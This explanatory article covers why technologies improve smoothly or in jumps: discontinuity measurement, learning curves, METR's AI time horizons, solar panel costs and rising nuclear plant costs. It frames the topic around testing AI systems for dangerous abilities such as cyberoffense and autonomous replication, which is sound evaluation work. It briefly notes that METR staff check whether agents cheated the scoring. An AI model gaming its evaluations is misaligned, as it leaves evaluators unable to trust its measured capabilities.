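# Why some technologies progress smoothly and others in jumps, and what this implies for dangerous AI capabilities

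## What smooth and lumpy progress mean and how they are measured

Technological progress is the improvement of a technology on some measure that people care about, such as the cost of a solar panel, the top speed of an aircraft or the share of exam questions a computer program answers correctly. Some of these measures improve steadily for decades, others barely change and then jump, and a few get worse. Economists and engineers have studied these patterns for more than a century, partly because steady progress makes future costs easier to forecast.

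Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have a further reason to care about this distinction, because some abilities would be dangerous in an AI system, such as breaking into computer networks (cyberoffense) or obtaining computers and running working copies of itself on them without human help (autonomous replication). If these abilities grow gradually, regular tests will find them while they are still weak. If they arrive in a jump, one system may fail a test and its successor may pass it easily a few months later, with no warning in between. How often to test therefore depends on which kind of progress researchers expect.

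Progress on a measure is *smooth* when each new value is close to what one would have predicted from past progress on that measure. It is *lumpy* when it comes in a few large steps with slow periods between them. A *discontinuity* is a single advance that equals many years of progress at the earlier rate. A *stall* is a long period in which a measure stops improving, or gets worse, although people keep working to improve it.

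Progress is smooth or lumpy on a particular measure, and one technology can be measured in many ways. For the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, one could track the cotton a gin cleans per minute in perfect conditions, the cotton a worker cleans per day, the cost of the cleaned cotton or the number of injuries. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases meant to inform forecasts about AI, estimates that Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 brought 10 to 25 years of progress at once in pounds cleaned per person per day. AI Impacts tentatively doubts that it also brought a large, sudden fall in cost.

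### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure behind the estimate for Whitney's gin. The researchers collect the best known values of a measure and decide whether the trend so far looks linear or exponential. They calculate how many years of progress the new advance represents at the trend's average rate, then subtract the years since the previous value. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

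Progress on an exponential trend is counted in doublings. Suppose a measure doubles every two years and then jumps 32-fold. Since $2^5 = 32$, it has gained five doublings, or ten years of progress. If the previous value was a year old, one year of that progress was expected, so the discontinuity is nine years, just short of AI Impacts' threshold.

The size of a jump in years depends heavily on the curve fitted to earlier progress, so the figure means little unless the curve is stated. Suppose the same measure rose from 1 to 32 over ten years and then jumped to 1,024. If the earlier growth was exponential, the jump equals ten years of progress. If it was linear, at an average of 3.1 units a year, the jump equals 320 years. Similarly, the SS *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13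 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Choosing a curve and classifying jumps both take judgement. AI Impacts leans towards exponentials in ambiguous cases, accepts a new, faster trend only after two surprising values in a row, and reserves the word "robust" for jumps that clearly leave a well-established trend.

This method gives no score to two kinds of abrupt event. The first is the initial appearance of something. The number of scooters of a given model goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such cases aside as common and uninteresting. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The second is catching up. If a measure stays flat for a century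 and then rises by a century's worth of progress at once, the subtraction leaves zero. That is reasonable for judging whether progress exceeded its past trend, but it means a technology could advance only in steps, each after twenty flat years, and never produce a discontinuity. People who have to be ready for each step would still call that progress lumpy.

### Learning curves

Time is not the only thing to plot progress against. A *learning curve* relates the cost of a technology to the total amount produced so far. In its common form,

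$$c(y) \propto y^{-\alpha},$$

where $c$ is the cost of a unit, $y$ is cumulative production and $\alpha$ sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by $2^{-\alpha}$, a number known as the *progress ratio*. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 0.8 as a typical value, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.32. The 200th item then costs 80% as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 64% as much. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in production, the cost is down to about 11%. The use of such curves in manufacturing goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft costs by Wright, and some people call the relation Wright's law.

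A technology can stay exactly on its learning curve while its cost flattens over time. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by 20%, a factory that makes the same number of units every year will take longer to achieve each saving. After its first ten years, it needs another ten to double its cumulative output, then twenty more to double it again. A flat stretch on a plot of cost against time may just mean that few units were made.

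The formula describes an average path, and real costs scatter around it. McNerney and his co-authors used a simple model in which a technology is a set of interacting components, each of which improves by trial and error. When many components share the cost, their gains average out and the total falls steadily. When a single component that rarely improves comes to dominate the cost, the total falls in large drops at random times, with long waits between them. A part or step whose slow improvement limits the whole is called a *bottleneck*.

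### Speed and continuity

Smooth progress can be extremely fast. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the face is still very steep. He was reviewing a forecast by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, with no single leap on the way. AI Impacts makes a similar point about AI that helps to build better AI. Each round of improvement would be only a little faster than the last, so strictly there would be no discontinuity, though it might look much like one from the outside.

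The speed of a trend also affects how large a jump appears when it is measured in years of progress. A 32-fold jump is worth ten years on a trend that doubles every two years, but only twenty months on one that doubles every four months. To reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on the faster trend, an advance would need thirty doublings at once, a factor of about a billion. Hardly anything in a fast-moving field can therefore count as a discontinuity by the historical standard, so finding none is not very reassuring. For dangerous abilities, it makes more sense to compare the size of a jump with the time between tests. On a four-month doubling trend, yearly tests would show an eightfold change each time even if progress were perfectly smooth.

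### Inputs, performance and consequences

Whether progress looks smooth or lumpy also depends on what is measured. A technology has inputs (money, labour, materials, computing power), a measured performance, and consequences in the world, and the three can follow different curves. Suppose the error rate of a self-driving car halves every year, and a regulator permits driverless taxis only below a fixed error rate. Performance improves smoothly, but the number of driverless journeys goes from zero to thousands in a week once the car meets the regulator's standard.

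Inputs can also grow faster than results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers came to use AI coding tools all day, wrote code faster and ran more experiments. But the company expects the overall pace of research to grow more slowly than these measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. Similarly, "can do 100% of jobs" in Davidson's forecast refers to ability, and actual automation has to wait until companies adapt the AI to particular tasks and supply the machinery, such as a robot body for plumbing.

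### How developers build and test AI models

An AI *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During *training*, the program works through enormous amounts of text or practice problems while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its answers. The main physical input to training is *computing power*, or compute, which researchers count in arithmetic operations. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during training. *Frontier models* are the most capable models at a given date. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the trained weights for anyone to download and run.

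Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one. A *token budget* caps how many tokens a model may read and write while attempting a task, which limits how much computing it can use. An *agent* is a model running inside software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools such as a command line and lets it take many steps in a row. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The rule may be graded, with credit for partial progress, or all-or-nothing.

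Test results depend on the tester's effort as well as on the model. Getting a model to show its full ability is called *elicitation*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes its process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the agent six independent times on each test task, around a thousand runs in all, with a limit on tokens and time for each run. Staff check afterwards whether the token budget was large enough and whether the agent cheated the scoring. The process takes at least one to two weeks. A weak scaffold or a tight budget can make a model look less capable than it is, and a later improvement in either can then be mistaken for a jump in the model's ability.

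### Time horizons

Most benchmarks report a percentage score, which is a poor measure of progress once it nears 100%. METR addresses this by measuring an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long human experts take to do tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

The estimate starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that attempts of one hour and four hours average to two. Agents then try the same tasks. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains, every attempt becomes a plain success or failure, and tasks with a graded score get a pass mark set at human performance. Finally the researchers fit a curve for each agent,

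$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t),$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$ the right-hand side is zero and the odds are even, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter. That gap implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6, or a cut of some 45% in the odds of success with each doubling of task length. Each task is all-or-nothing, but the horizon can still move gradually, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours and a slightly better agent passes slightly more of them.

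The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people; agents usually finish much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

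This unevenness makes it harder to predict an agent's chances on long tasks from its record on short ones. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute of human-equivalent work. That would make such predictions possible, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, since $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that horizon data cannot establish this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same declining pattern even if the risk within each task is constant.

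The differences between tasks seem to be large. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In 83% of cases, all of an AI's runs at a given task had the same outcome. If the runs had been independent and the chance of success had depended only on the AI and the task's length, the figure would have been about 60%. The time a task takes a person therefore leaves much uncertainty about whether a particular AI can do it.

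The individual estimates are also imprecise. A note for METR (2026) by one of the original paper's main authors gives the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Part of the uncertainty comes from the human times, because METR had no valid ones for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how such uncertainties affect the results. A plausible systematic error in the human times moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifts by less than 10% in every variation tested. Stronger professionals may have taken on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but there was no data to test for this bias. With that reservation, time horizons are fairly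 good evidence on whether progress has been smooth, but poor evidence on whether a given model has crossed a given threshold.

Even for judging smoothness, time horizons are an imperfect measure, because equal steps in horizon don't always reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks which take people from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A modest gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, which would look like a jump on the chart, while the same tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. This distortion turned out to be local. When they plotted estimated ability directly, after rescaling, the result almost matched METR's original curve. They warn, though, that longer tasks could include other ranges where difficulty barely changes with task length or rises steeply.

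Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. The METR author's note puts them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks in which an AI operates a computer by looking at the screen. The spread is wide even within AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports in-house OpenAI figures showing that agents completed unaided 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

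By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few long tasks. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that called for judgement. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

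## Solar panels: costs that fall steadily with production

A photovoltaic module, or solar panel, is a flat assembly of silicon cells that turn sunlight into electricity. Manufacturers price modules in dollars per watt of output in full sun. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a price of $256 per watt for 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. At that price, the first practical use was on a satellite, Vanguard I, in 1958. By 2013 a watt cost $0.82, about 2,330 times less after adjusting for inflation. At the end of 2025 it cost $0.09, according to the industry's annual technology roadmap (ITRPV, 2026).

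ITRPV also fits a learning curve to the prices since 1976. Each doubling of cumulative shipments, which reached 3,178 gigawatts by the end of 2025, went with a price fall of 26%, a progress ratio of 0.74. Actual prices can differ from the curve for years at a time. They were far from it between 2003 and 2012, a period that included a shortage of purified silicon, and they dropped steeply in 2023 and 2024, when factories could make far more panels than anyone was buying. In 2025 China stopped the building of excess capacity and the price rose by about 9%, whereas the curve would have predicted a fall of about 10% from that year's 29% growth in cumulative shipments. The slope also depends on the starting date. A curve fitted only to the years since 2006 gives a fall of 40.8% per doubling, probably in part because that period begins during the silicon shortage and ends after the price crash.

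These deviations are still small compared with a discontinuity. Farmer and Lafond estimate that module prices fell by about 10% a year on average from 1980 to 2013, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points in the yearly change, so a 5% rise in one year is unremarkable. AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity is getting ten years ahead of trend. To reach it in a single year, the price would have to fall by two-thirds, nearly seven standard deviations from the average. Farmer and Lafond's data include no yearly drop that large.

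The decline may slow now that shipments have stopped growing. Manufacturers shipped 706 gigawatts in 2025, almost the same as the year before. At that level, the next doubling of the cumulative total will take four and a half years. If costs fall 26% over that time, the decline will average 6% to 7% a year.

The choice of price also matters. The $0.09 is an average on the world spot market. American buyers were paying about $0.285 in February 2026, according to PV Tech's *PERC module prices up 20% in the US* (2026), while a benchmark for Chinese exports was $0.109 in late July, according to *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). Long historical series combine data from different sources. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources to cover 1975 to 2024, and uses European prices for the most recent years. Farmer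 and Lafond note that the other costs of a solar power system have fallen more slowly than module costs in recent years, so solar electricity has not become cheaper as fast as solar panels have.

### What made panels cheaper

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, looked inside the curve. They studied manufacturing costs, because prices also reflect competition between sellers. Their starting point was an equation for the cost of a module, which in simplified form is

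$$\text{cost per watt} = \frac{\text{silicon} + \text{other materials} + \text{plant costs}}{\text{watts per module} \times \text{yield}}.$$

Yield is the share of production that is free of faults. Plant costs cover labour, electricity, maintenance and the wear of equipment, all of which cost less per module in a bigger factory. Kavlak and colleagues filled in the equation for three years, in 2015 dollars per watt:

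| Cost component | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 10.88 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Other materials | 9.17 | 1.19 | 0.56 |
| Plant costs | 9.01 | 2.33 | 0.38 |
| Total | 29.07 | 4.08 | 1.08 |

The fall in cost is hard to divide among its causes because the gains multiply. Doubling a module's efficiency, the share of sunlight it converts into electricity, halves every cost in the equation, so the dollars saved depend on how high those costs are at the time. Kavlak and colleagues treated the change as a long series of tiny steps and added up what each variable contributed at each step, using an approximation that makes the contributions sum to the total.

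Over the whole period, efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2% and accounted for 23% of the cost reduction. (Typical new modules are now at about 23.5%.) Cheaper non-silicon materials contributed 21%, cheaper silicon 16%, and using less silicon 14%, as wafers thinned from 500 to 180 micrometres and less went to waste. Larger wafers and larger factories contributed 11% each, and higher yield 7%. A residual term in the plant costs slightly offset these reductions. Efficiency contributed most before 2001. After that, plant size did, accounting for 36% of the fall as the typical factory grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts a year. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that the even spread of causes may explain why the decline was so steady.

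How evenly the fall in cost seems to be spread across causes depends on the cost equation. In an earlier study, Nemet attributed 46% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to plant size, compared with 8% in the newer analysis. Nemet assumed that all costs shrink as factories grow, and left out materials other than silicon. The newer analysis seems more realistic, but dividing the causes more finely can always make the spread look more even, for example by counting the price and quantity of silicon separately. The cost components in the table are better evidence of an even spread. Each was about a third of the total in 1980 and fell at least 16-fold by 2012, so none kept the total from falling.

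Kavlak and colleagues also broke down the fall in cost by the kind of activity that produced it. They attribute 59% to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and only 7% to learning by doing, by which they mean small improvements from repeating a routine manufacturing process. So "learning curve" is a somewhat misleading name, at least for solar panels. They credit government policies that expanded the market with about 60% of the fall, on the rough assumption that private firms, responding to that market, did half of the useful research.

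In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, Green (2019) objects that this kind of accounting overlooks chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. Both can be right, since the accounting shows which improvements lowered the cost, and Green's objection is about why people made them when they did.

### How well past costs predict later ones

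Solar could be a lucky case, chosen in hindsight because its cost curve is so regular. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested forecasting rules on 62 technologies, from industrial chemicals to computer hardware and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. It used hindcasting, which means fitting each rule only to data up to some past year, forecasting later costs and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs.

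Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, did best of the six rules. The general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of production, came a close second. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They also used Moore's law and data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems, with an expected error of a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

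The near-tie between the two laws has a simple explanation, which goes back to an economist named Sahal. Suppose cost falls exponentially at rate $m$ and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate $g$. Then

$$c \propto e^{-mt}, \quad y \propto e^{gt} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \propto y^{-m/g},$$

which is Wright's law with $\alpha = m/g$. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth of production in almost every technology, so the two laws made almost the same forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that their errors, too, usually have the same sign and a similar size. This is awkward for policy. If production drives costs down, a government can make panels cheaper by subsidising purchases, and if time alone does it, the subsidy achieves nothing. Forecasting records cannot settle the matter while production and time rise together.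 The breakdown by Kavlak and colleagues is more useful here, because it names mechanisms, such as plant size, that depend on the size of the market.

Farmer and Lafond took the simpler of the two laws and asked how large its errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock:

$$\ln c_{t+1} = \ln c_t + \mu + n_t.$$

Shocks accumulate, so nothing pulls the cost back to its old line after a bad year. They estimated $\mu$ from the latest five yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. According to the model, the squared error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead should grow in proportion to

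$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of yearly changes used. The first term comes from the accumulating shocks. The second comes from having estimated the trend slightly wrong, a mistake that compounds every year and, with $m = 5$, becomes the larger problem after five years. The real errors grew with $\tau$ as predicted, but their squares were about twice as large as in the simplest version. Letting each year's shock carry over partly into the next removed the discrepancy.

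Farmer and Lafond then published a forecast for solar module prices using data up to 2013. Their formula gives a median price for 2025 of about 25 cents per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about 5 cents to $1.27. ITRPV's 9 cents is roughly 6.5 cents in 2013 dollars. Allowing for some differences between the price series, the actual price fell inside the range but close to the bottom. The top of the range is about 25 times the bottom, so even for a technology known for steady progress, the trend is much better for forecasting a few years ahead than twelve.

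Two features of the data limit how well these results apply to other technologies. First, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, so their error estimates apply to technologies known to be improving. Second, technologies that improved faster were less predictable, a pattern Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year, with yearly swings of about the same size. The cost of DNA sequencing more than halved in an average year, with swings nearly as large as the trend.

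The slope of a trend can also change. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law almost perfectly, but a statistical test for breaks suggests that each doubling of cumulative production has reduced costs more since 2010 than it did before. The paper's central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040, assuming the recent growth in launches continues.

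### A model of trial and error

A rule can forecast well without explaining anything. The model by McNerney and colleagues is an attempt to derive the learning curve from how designs improve. A technology consists of $n$ components, which may be physical parts or steps in a manufacturing process, and its total cost is the sum of their costs. The components interact. If a factory replaces a forklift with a conveyor belt, the packing station next to it may have to change as well. In the basic version, a change to any component affects the costs of $d$ components, counting the one that changes. Improvement then proceeds by repeated attempts:

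1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the $d$ components whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before. Otherwise, discard them.

The case of a single component already gives a learning curve. Let its cost $c$ start at 1, and let every attempt draw a new cost evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that a draw beats the current cost is simply $c$. When it does, the new cost lies anywhere between 0 and $c$, so on average the cost drops by $c/2$. The expected fall per attempt is the product of the two:

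$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -c \times \frac{c}{2} = -\frac{c^2}{2}.$$

The solution is $c(t) = 2/(t+2)$, which for large $t$ is proportional to $1/t$. This shortcut gets the shape right, but its result approaches twice the true average because it treats the cost as always equal to its average. The exact average is $1/(1+t)$, the expected value of the lowest of $t$ random draws. It takes 9 attempts to bring the expected cost down to 0.1 and 99 to reach 0.01. Each success halves the cost on average, but halving the cost also halves the chance that the next attempt will beat it. Each further halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the last, which gives a learning curve with a progress ratio of 50%.

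Real technologies improve more slowly, for two reasons in the model. The first is that good ideas may be rarer than an even draw implies. McNerney and colleagues let the chance of drawing a cost below $c$ be proportional to $c^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to improve a component. Beating a cost of 0.1 takes about ten attempts when $\gamma = 1$, which is the even draw, and about a hundred when $\gamma = 2$.

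The other reason is interaction. An attempt that changes $d$ costs at once succeeds only if the new costs are low when added together, which gets much less likely as $d$ grows. Take $\gamma = 1$ and suppose every component is down to a tenth of its maximum cost. An attempt then succeeds 10% of the time if $d = 1$, 2% of the time if $d = 2$, and about 0.1% of the time if $d = 4$. In general the chance of success is proportional to $c^{\gamma d}$, and the size of a typical success is proportional to $c$, so

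$$\frac{dc}{dt} \propto -c^{\gamma d + 1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}.$$

This has the form of the learning curve, with $\alpha = 1/(\gamma d)$. If $\gamma d = 3$, then $\alpha = 1/3$ and each doubling of attempts multiplies the cost by $2^{-1/3} \approx 0.79$, close to the 80% typical of real technologies. Solar's 26% fall per doubling would correspond to a $\gamma d$ of about 2.3. The exponent does not depend on the number of components $n$. A machine with a thousand parts takes longer to settle onto its curve than one with ten, but it then improves by the same percentage per doubling, provided each part affects the same number of others in both machines. Comparing these results with data requires assuming that cumulative production is a reasonable stand-in for the number of attempts.

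In real designs some components affect many others and some affect few. What counts then is the easiest way to improve each component. Suppose that redesigning a pump disturbs five components, but redesigning its bracket disturbs only two, the bracket and the pump. The pump's cost can then fall through work on the bracket, and its effective number is two. Every component has such a number, the size of the smallest group of changes that includes it. The largest of these numbers in the whole design is $d^*$, which McNerney and colleagues call the design complexity. The component with that number improves most slowly, makes up more and more of the total cost and eventually sets the pace, so in general

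$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\gamma d^*}.$$

### Steady declines and staircases

The model's second result is that how far a single technology strays from the average depends on how many of its components are tied for slowest to improve.

Suppose a product has 100 components that cost $1 each, and every year each component has a 10% chance of an improvement that halves its cost. (In the full model the chance shrinks as the cost falls, but a fixed chance is good enough for one year.) On average, ten components improve and the total cost falls by $5. Luck changes this only a little, and in most years the saving is between $3.50 and $6.50.

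Now suppose the product has one component that costs $90 and ten that cost $1 each, and each component has the same 10% chance of halving in cost every year. The total is again $100 and the average saving is again $5 a year. But in nine years out of ten the expensive component does not improve, and the total falls by about 50 cents. In the remaining year it falls by about $45. The expensive component has a 35% chance of going ten years without improving, and a 12% chance of going twenty. An analyst who had seen only years without that improvement would estimate the trend at about 50 cents a year, and would then mistake the $45 drop for about ninety years of progress at once.

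McNerney and colleagues simulated the same contrast with three designs of seven components each, running each 50,000 times. In one design, four components tied for slowest to improve, each with an effective number of two. The total cost stayed close to its average path because random variation in the four components averaged out. In another, one component had an effective number of four and the next slowest had two. That component came to make up nearly all of the cost, and the total fell in steps, with longer and longer waits between them. After each large drop, the other components briefly made up a significant share of the cost again, and the total fell at their faster rate until the slowest component again made up most of it. The third design, with two equally slow components, gave an intermediate result.

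In all three designs, the average over many runs followed a power law. A technology that improves in steps therefore has a smooth expected curve, but we can observe only one run of history, not the average. Knowing its long-run rate of improvement does little to help predict when the next step will come.

Solar fits the steady case reasonably well because its cost was divided among silicon, other materials and plant costs, all of which kept falling. But silicon briefly became a bottleneck. Until the mid-2000s, panel makers relied largely on silicon that the chip industry had rejected. Around 2006 their demand overtook the chip industry's, and silicon prices surged until producers built more plants. The shortage probably delayed the industry by only a few years because added capacity was enough to end it, whereas waiting for a rare discovery could take much longer.

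The averaging works for any measure that adds up across components. The chance of completing a chain of steps is instead the product of the chances of completing each step, so if one step nearly always fails, the overall chance stays near zero however much the others improve.

### Tests and omissions

The direct way to test the model would be to map the interactions inside many technologies, calculate each one's $d^*$ and compare it with how fast the technology improved. Such maps require long interviews with engineers, and Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, found only one published map for a technology with a known rate of improvement, so they used patents instead. For each of 27 technologies, they took the 100 most cited patents and counted six words, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", that tend to appear where inventors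 describe one part of a design causing trouble for another.

Aircraft and electric power transmission had some of the highest counts, and CT scanners and 3D printing some of the lowest. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, with a p-value of 0.002. In 20 random subsets of 14 technologies it ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, though the subsets overlap so much that this is a weak check. The count accounts for about a third of the variation in rates, which is respectable support for the idea that interactions slow progress, given how crude the measure is.

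There is also a physical reason to expect it. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argues that machines handling a lot of power, such as jet engines, create side effects on the same scale, and that tight weight limits force single parts to do several jobs. Chips handle very little power, so their designers can keep the parts from disturbing one another.

This test concerns only the speed of improvement. There is much less evidence for the second result, that a few dominant bottlenecks make costs fall in steps. Solar is consistent with it, but solar is only one technology, and two of the three people who analysed its costs had helped to build the model. The result follows from simple arithmetic about averages, so it is likely to hold wherever costs are concentrated in one component that is hard to improve. The model can't be used to work out how often that happens, which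 requires data on real technologies.

The model also leaves out much else. Its attempts are random and don't draw on earlier ones, whereas real engineers learn from failed designs and work harder when there is money in it. Demand and research budgets seem to have mattered a great deal for solar, but in the model they affect only the number of attempts. The network of interactions is fixed, so the model can't represent a redesign that separates two troublesome parts or a device that works on a new physical principle. Such a device need not cause a jump, however. ITRPV projects that mass production of tandem cells, which add a second light-absorbing layer to silicon, will start around 2027. It projects that their module efficiency will be about 27.4% in 2028, roughly a sixth higher than that of today's typical panels.

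Finally, costs in the model can never rise, because step 4 discards every change that would raise them. In practice, costs can rise when an input becomes scarce, as silicon did, or when regulators or customers ask for a safer product that costs more to make.

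## Nuclear power plants: costs that stalled and rose

Nuclear power is the standard example of a technology that became more expensive as the industry gained experience. A nuclear plant boils water with the heat of splitting uranium atoms and uses the steam to drive a turbine. Running costs are low, so debates about its economics mostly concern construction costs. Analysts usually quote an *overnight cost* per kilowatt of capacity, which excludes interest on loans, as if the plant had been built in one night.

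*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) fitted a learning curve to 107 American plants. Overnight cost rose 115% with each doubling of cumulative capacity, a progress ratio of 2.15, compared with 0.74 for solar panels. Forecasts for nuclear power typically assume that each doubling will lower costs by 1% to 10%.

### The French and American records

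France had better conditions for learning than most countries. Between the early 1970s and 2000, a single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built 58 reactors of the same general type, most of them derived from American designs. EDF managed the construction itself. Its early policy was to save engineers' proposed improvements for the next series and change nothing in the current one.

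The cost of building French reactors rose anyway. In *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, Grubler (2009) had no figures for individual reactors, so he divided each year's construction spending among the reactors under way. In 1998 francs, he estimates costs of about 4,200 per kilowatt in 1974, 7,000 in 1984, 10,000 in 1990 and 14,500 for the last four reactors, which EDF built between 1984 and 1999. In 2008 dollars, costs rose from about $850 to $2,900 per kilowatt. His upper and lower estimates imply that they rose by a factor of 3 to 4.2. Average construction time doubled from 63 months in the first series to 126 in the last, while running costs per unit of electricity hardly changed after 1984. The journal version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), calls the rise in construction costs "negative learning by doing".

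The American rise was steeper. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, puts overnight costs at roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s and up to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after 1979, in 2010 dollars. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and regulators responded with new requirements. The median cost of plants under construction at the time was 2.8 times that of earlier ones. But costs had already risen by 190% across the 48 reactors that builders began from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $7,730 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

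### A wider dataset and its critics

France and the United States might not be typical. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

Pielke gives some of their figures, again in 2010 dollars. Japan's earliest reactors cost $6,500 to $12,400 per kilowatt. The cost fell to between $1,300 and $2,400 for reactors begun through the late 1970s, then rose to between $2,200 and $5,700 for those begun from the 1980s to 2004. South Korea's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500. Two begun in 1997 cost $1,690, and four begun between 2008 and 2013 cost $1,762 to $2,061. China, which is not in the dataset, may be another exception. *Can China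 break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that overnight costs leave out the cost of delay. According to figures cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues, interest, which overnight costs exclude, made up about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65% for plants begun a decade later. If overnight costs doubled between those two groups, total costs rose 3.7-fold. High interest rates in the 1970s, which have nothing to do with how well builders learn, probably account for part of that rise.

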